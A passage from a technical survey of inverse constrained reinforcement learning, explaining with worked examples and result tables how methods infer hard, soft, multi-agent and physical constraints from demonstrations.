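Forbidding anything that nobody demonstrated makes the demonstrations at least slightly more probable. Without a stopping rule, the method would therefore forbid every path except the demonstrated ones. A common rule is to stop when the next constraint would raise the likelihood by less than some threshold.

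Checking every state and action separately is impractical when there are infinitely many. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to give each action in each state a score $z(s,a)$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a path, $z(\xi)$, is the product of the scores along it and replaces the indicator in the formula above. Training alternates between finding a good policy under the current scores and adjusting the network in the direction

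$$\text{average of } \nabla \log z(\xi) \text{ over demonstrations} \;-\; \text{average of } \nabla \log z(\xi) \text{ over the policy's paths}.$$

This lowers the scores of actions that the policy takes but the demonstrator doesn't. If the policy keeps crossing the shorter bridge, the network gradually learns to forbid crossing it. A penalty on low scores discourages unnecessary constraints. Anwar and colleagues found that the learned constraints also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards.

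*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids repeated training by first learning how an unconstrained agent would behave. Sampling from that model shows how often such an agent would break each candidate constraint. A robot that knows the agent's reward and dynamics beforehand can do this work in advance and then infer constraints in real time.

### Demonstrators who break the rule

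On the eleventh morning, the commuter turns right by mistake. A hard constraint against the right road gives the data a probability of zero, so the observer has to drop it and conclude that the commuter chooses at random. Under random choice, the probability of the eleven mornings is 1 in 2,048. A model in which the commuter violates the constraint 10% of the time makes the same mornings 71 times more probable. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it.

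The neural version doesn't fail so abruptly, because the network's scores never reach exactly zero. For these eleven mornings, the best-fitting score for the right road is 0.1. But multiplying a path's weight by 0.1 has the same effect as lowering its reward by 2.3, so the observer can no longer tell whether the commuter sometimes breaks a rule against taking the right road or just dislikes that road.

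Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on simulated robots and cars. They imposed the constraints themselves because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers follow. In one test, a running robot had to stay on one side of a line, and random actions made it break this rule in 20%, 50% or 80% of its demonstrations. The more often the demonstrator broke the rule, the more often the learned policies did. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but it also deteriorated sharply at 80%.

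The learned policies often broke the rules even when the demonstrations obeyed them. Liu and colleagues proposed a variational method, which learns a probability distribution over each score instead of a single number. The resulting policies were more cautious, and they broke the constraint less often than Anwar and colleagues' policies in six of seven tasks. But the violation rate was still 59% for a swimming robot and 31% for a car that had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

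### Limits on average cost

A soft constraint limits the expected cost of behaviour instead of forbidding particular actions. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the demonstrator must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon.$$

Gaurav and colleagues give the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies the limit to every trip, while a soft constraint applies it to the average, so some trips may use 4 units if others use less than 3. In the two-road example, a cost of 1 for turning right and a budget of 0.1 would allow a right turn on one morning in ten.

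Their algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward within the current budget. It then raises the cost of that policy and earlier ones as far as possible while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the budget. It repeats these steps until no policy within the budget earns more reward than the demonstrator. They prove that an idealised version reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour if only one policy achieves the demonstrator's return. The practical version has no such guarantee, but it recovered the true constraints well in simulation. The table gives the mean squared error.

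| Task | Anwar and colleagues' method | Gaurav and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Second gridworld | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Balancing a pole, one side forbidden | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Balancing a pole, staying near the middle | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Gaurav and colleagues mostly reused the older method's published settings and suggest that the method may need careful tuning for each constraint, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

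Soft constraints tolerate occasional violations, but they also make a demonstrator's mistakes count as allowed behavior. If the right-hand road is faster, a planner with a budget of 0.1 will deliberately take it on one morning in ten. That is reasonable if the commuter had such a budget, but not if the commuter was trying never to turn right and once forgot. Gaurav and colleagues expect a related problem with suboptimal demonstrators, for whom their method would probably infer nonexistent constraints that make the mistakes optimal. For the maze agent from an earlier section, who missed a distant star because the route was hard to find, the method would then infer that a wall blocked the way.

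### Choosing how cautious to be

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The method learns a distribution over how safe each trajectory is and uses a low estimate from it instead of the average. For example, suppose comparisons with the demonstrations provide the equivalent of ten observations that a manoeuvre is safe and none that it is unsafe. The average estimate of its safety is 92%, but the estimate at 90% confidence is 81%. With 100 such observations, the estimates are 99% and 98%, so the constraint loosens as evidence accumulates.

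In four of five robot tasks, the policies learned at 70% confidence broke the true constraint in fewer than 30% of trajectories. Raising the confidence reduced both violations and rewards. Adding demonstrations increased the rewards at a fixed confidence, so a user whose policy gets too little reward can collect more data instead of accepting more risk.

These violation rates are encouraging, but they don't test the confidence level directly, because a constraint that is slightly too loose might lead to violations on every trip or on none. The guarantee also protects only against constraints that are too loose, so an observer could still mistake a habit for a rule and infer a constraint that is too strict. Demonstrators who break the rule are a greater problem, because the method assumes that they obey it and would count their violations as evidence of safety.

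### All the constraints that fit

The observer can also describe every constraint that would explain the behaviour, as with feasible reward sets. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the reward advantage $A(s,a)$. This is how much more reward the demonstrator would expect from taking action $a$ once and then returning to their usual policy than from following that policy throughout. The feasible costs are

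$$c(s,a) = \eta(s,a)\,A(s,a) + W(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,W(s'),$$

where $W(s)$ is the demonstrator's expected future cost and $\eta$ is non-negative. The first term is positive for actions that would have earned more but that the demonstrator never took, and zero for the demonstrator's own actions. The remaining terms have the same form as potential shaping. For hard constraints, $W$ is zero and they disappear. For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state.

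This approach gives a different answer in the two-road example. If the roads are equally good, the right road has an advantage of zero, so the formula doesn't require it to be forbidden, however many times the commuter goes left. The maximum entropy observer reached odds of 1,024 to 1 by assuming that an unconstrained commuter would choose between equal roads at random, but an optimal commuter could always take the same one. Yue and colleagues' informal description is less precise than their formula, since it treats an equally rewarding path that the demonstrator avoids as a violation.

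### Demonstrators with different aims

Watching people with different aims can help separate rules from preferences. If one hiker likes grass, another likes rocks, and neither steps in the water, a shared rule against stepping in the water becomes more plausible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to infer rewards and constraints together.

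Their method, MOCI, starts with a fixed number of demonstrator types but no labels for which demonstrator belongs to which type. It estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type, fits a reward for each type, and then adds the shared constraint that most increases the probability of all the data. It repeats these steps and stops adding constraints when the improvement falls below a threshold.

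On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Most of this improvement must have come from something other than modelling several types, perhaps from learning the reward instead of taking it as given. In a separate test with 50 sets of demonstrations from two types, the error was 0.023 when MOCI assumed two types and 0.027 when it assumed one, a small difference compared with the variation between sets.

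MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that neither hiker had any reason to visit. It gave water a negative weight in both hikers' rewards too, so dislike of water could explain part of why they avoided it. Demonstrators with more varied goals would help with the harmless tiles, because someone would eventually want to cross them. MOCI can't represent soft constraints, and a single accidental step into the water would remove that tile from the list of candidate constraints.

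### Keeping one's distance

When several agents interact, a constraint can depend on their joint behavior, as when two robots must stay a minimum distance apart. A demonstrator who keeps away from another agent may be following such a constraint, may dislike being close, or may expect the other agent to move.

Suppose that a robot has to pass another one, and that passing $x$ metres away costs it $x^2$ in lost time and energy. The observer sees it pass at 2 metres. Each of the following robots would do so:

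- The first obeys a rule to stay at least 2 metres away.
- The second has no rule but dislikes closeness, which adds a cost of $16/x$.
- The third needs only half a metre of clearance but expects that the other robot might swerve by up to 1.5 metres.

The observer can distinguish them by changing the situation.

| Reason for the distance | Original distance | If the detour costs twice as much | If the other robot is switched off |
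|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Preference | 2 m | 1.6 m | 2 m |
| Forecast | 2 m | 2 m | 0.5 m |

Published methods often assume, rather than infer, whether avoiding collisions is a constraint or a preference. *ALGAMES* (2021), a program that predicts how several cars will move, represents interactions such as avoiding collisions as constraints, and its equilibrium is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations* treats collision avoidance as a preference, and recovers it from simulated traffic along with each driver's desired speed. An observer who only wants to predict the next few seconds may not need to choose between these assumptions, but one who wants to know whether a driver in a hurry will come closer to other cars does need to choose.

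### Constraints from equilibrium behaviour

If the observer knows the agents' costs, it can infer a constraint when an agent would gain by moving but doesn't. The robot above would save time by passing slightly closer than 2 metres, so something must be preventing it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions generalize this idea. At a locally optimal solution, a constraint affects the agent's choice only if it is binding, meaning that the agent is at the limit.

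*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) applies these conditions to a single agent with linear constraints. It shows that the observer can recover such constraints exactly if it knows how many there are and when each is binding, and has enough different binding points. For a straight wall on a flat floor, two points where the robot touches the wall are enough. If the robot never comes near the wall, the observer learns only that the places it visited are allowed. When the observer doesn't know which points are binding, the paper's method searches for the constraints that come closest to satisfying the conditions.

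Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, extend this approach to games. They assume that no agent could improve its path by changing it slightly while the others keep to theirs, and they impose the resulting conditions on every agent at once. An integer program searches over which constraints bind at which moments. The method deliberately underestimates both the safe set and the unsafe set, leaving some positions undecided. If the assumptions hold, it never labels a dangerous position safe or a safe one dangerous.

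Interaction can also hide a shared constraint from an observer who studies only one agent. Suppose two robots must stay 2 metres apart, and one drives straight ahead while the other makes the whole detour. The first robot's path would be best with or without the rule, so only the second robot's path shows that a rule exists.

The observer may also need to infer everyone's rewards, and the recordings may be split among several learners. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list a maximum-likelihood approach to this problem by Liu and Zhu among the methods for several agents. An outer loop adjusts the constraints, and an inner loop fits the corresponding rewards and policies. The learners occasionally exchange their estimates, and in the long run they agree on a solution that small adjustments cannot improve. But their agreement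 doesn't show that they have correctly separated the effects of rewards from those of constraints. For example, learners who all saw the same robot pass at 2 metres could agree that a constraint required this distance when it was actually a preference.

### Inferring a partner's physical limits

*Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, published in October 2026 by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, deals with constraints that belong to one agent. A helper robot watches two other robots carry an object. One of the two has an unknown fault, such as a joint that can't move quickly. The helper then replaces the healthy robot and has to work with the faulty one to carry an object past obstacles.

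The faulty robot's actions don't show what else it could have done. The healthy robot may also compensate for the fault. If each robot would normally supply half of the force but the faulty one can supply only 30%, the healthy one supplies 70% and the object moves as usual. Ye and colleagues therefore use both robots' actions to infer the fault. They assume a quantal response model, in which the robots share a goal and respond noisily to each other. For each fault on a list of possible faults, they calculate the probability of both robots' actions given that fault. In the harder tasks, they approximate this probability with neural networks.

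The table shows the error in the inferred limits, where 0 means that they are entirely correct.

| Task | One demonstration: faulty robot only | One demonstration: both robots | Eight demonstrations: faulty robot only | Eight demonstrations: both robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a rod on a flat surface | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Carrying a beam with fixed arms | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
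| Carrying a beam with mobile arms | 0.201 | 0.190 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Watching both robots helped most when there were few demonstrations of the rod task, and it continued to help in the two beam tasks.

The inferred limits also made the helper much more successful. With eight demonstrations, it completed 93%, 85% and 63% of the new tasks, in the order of the table. A helper that knew the true limits completed 96%, 89% and 70%, while one that ignored the limits completed 52%, 0% and 26%. Copying the demonstrated actions failed every time, because the obstacles required movements that the demonstrations didn't contain.

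Physical limits suit this kind of inference well because a robot can't accidentally exceed what its joints allow, so no demonstration violates the constraint by mistake. The helper was also given the goals, the physics and a complete list of possible faults, and the demonstrations came from the same behavioural model that it used to interpret them. A healthy partner that was saving energy would not fit that model. Its companion would compensate as it would for a broken joint, and the helper could mistake the energy saving for a fault.
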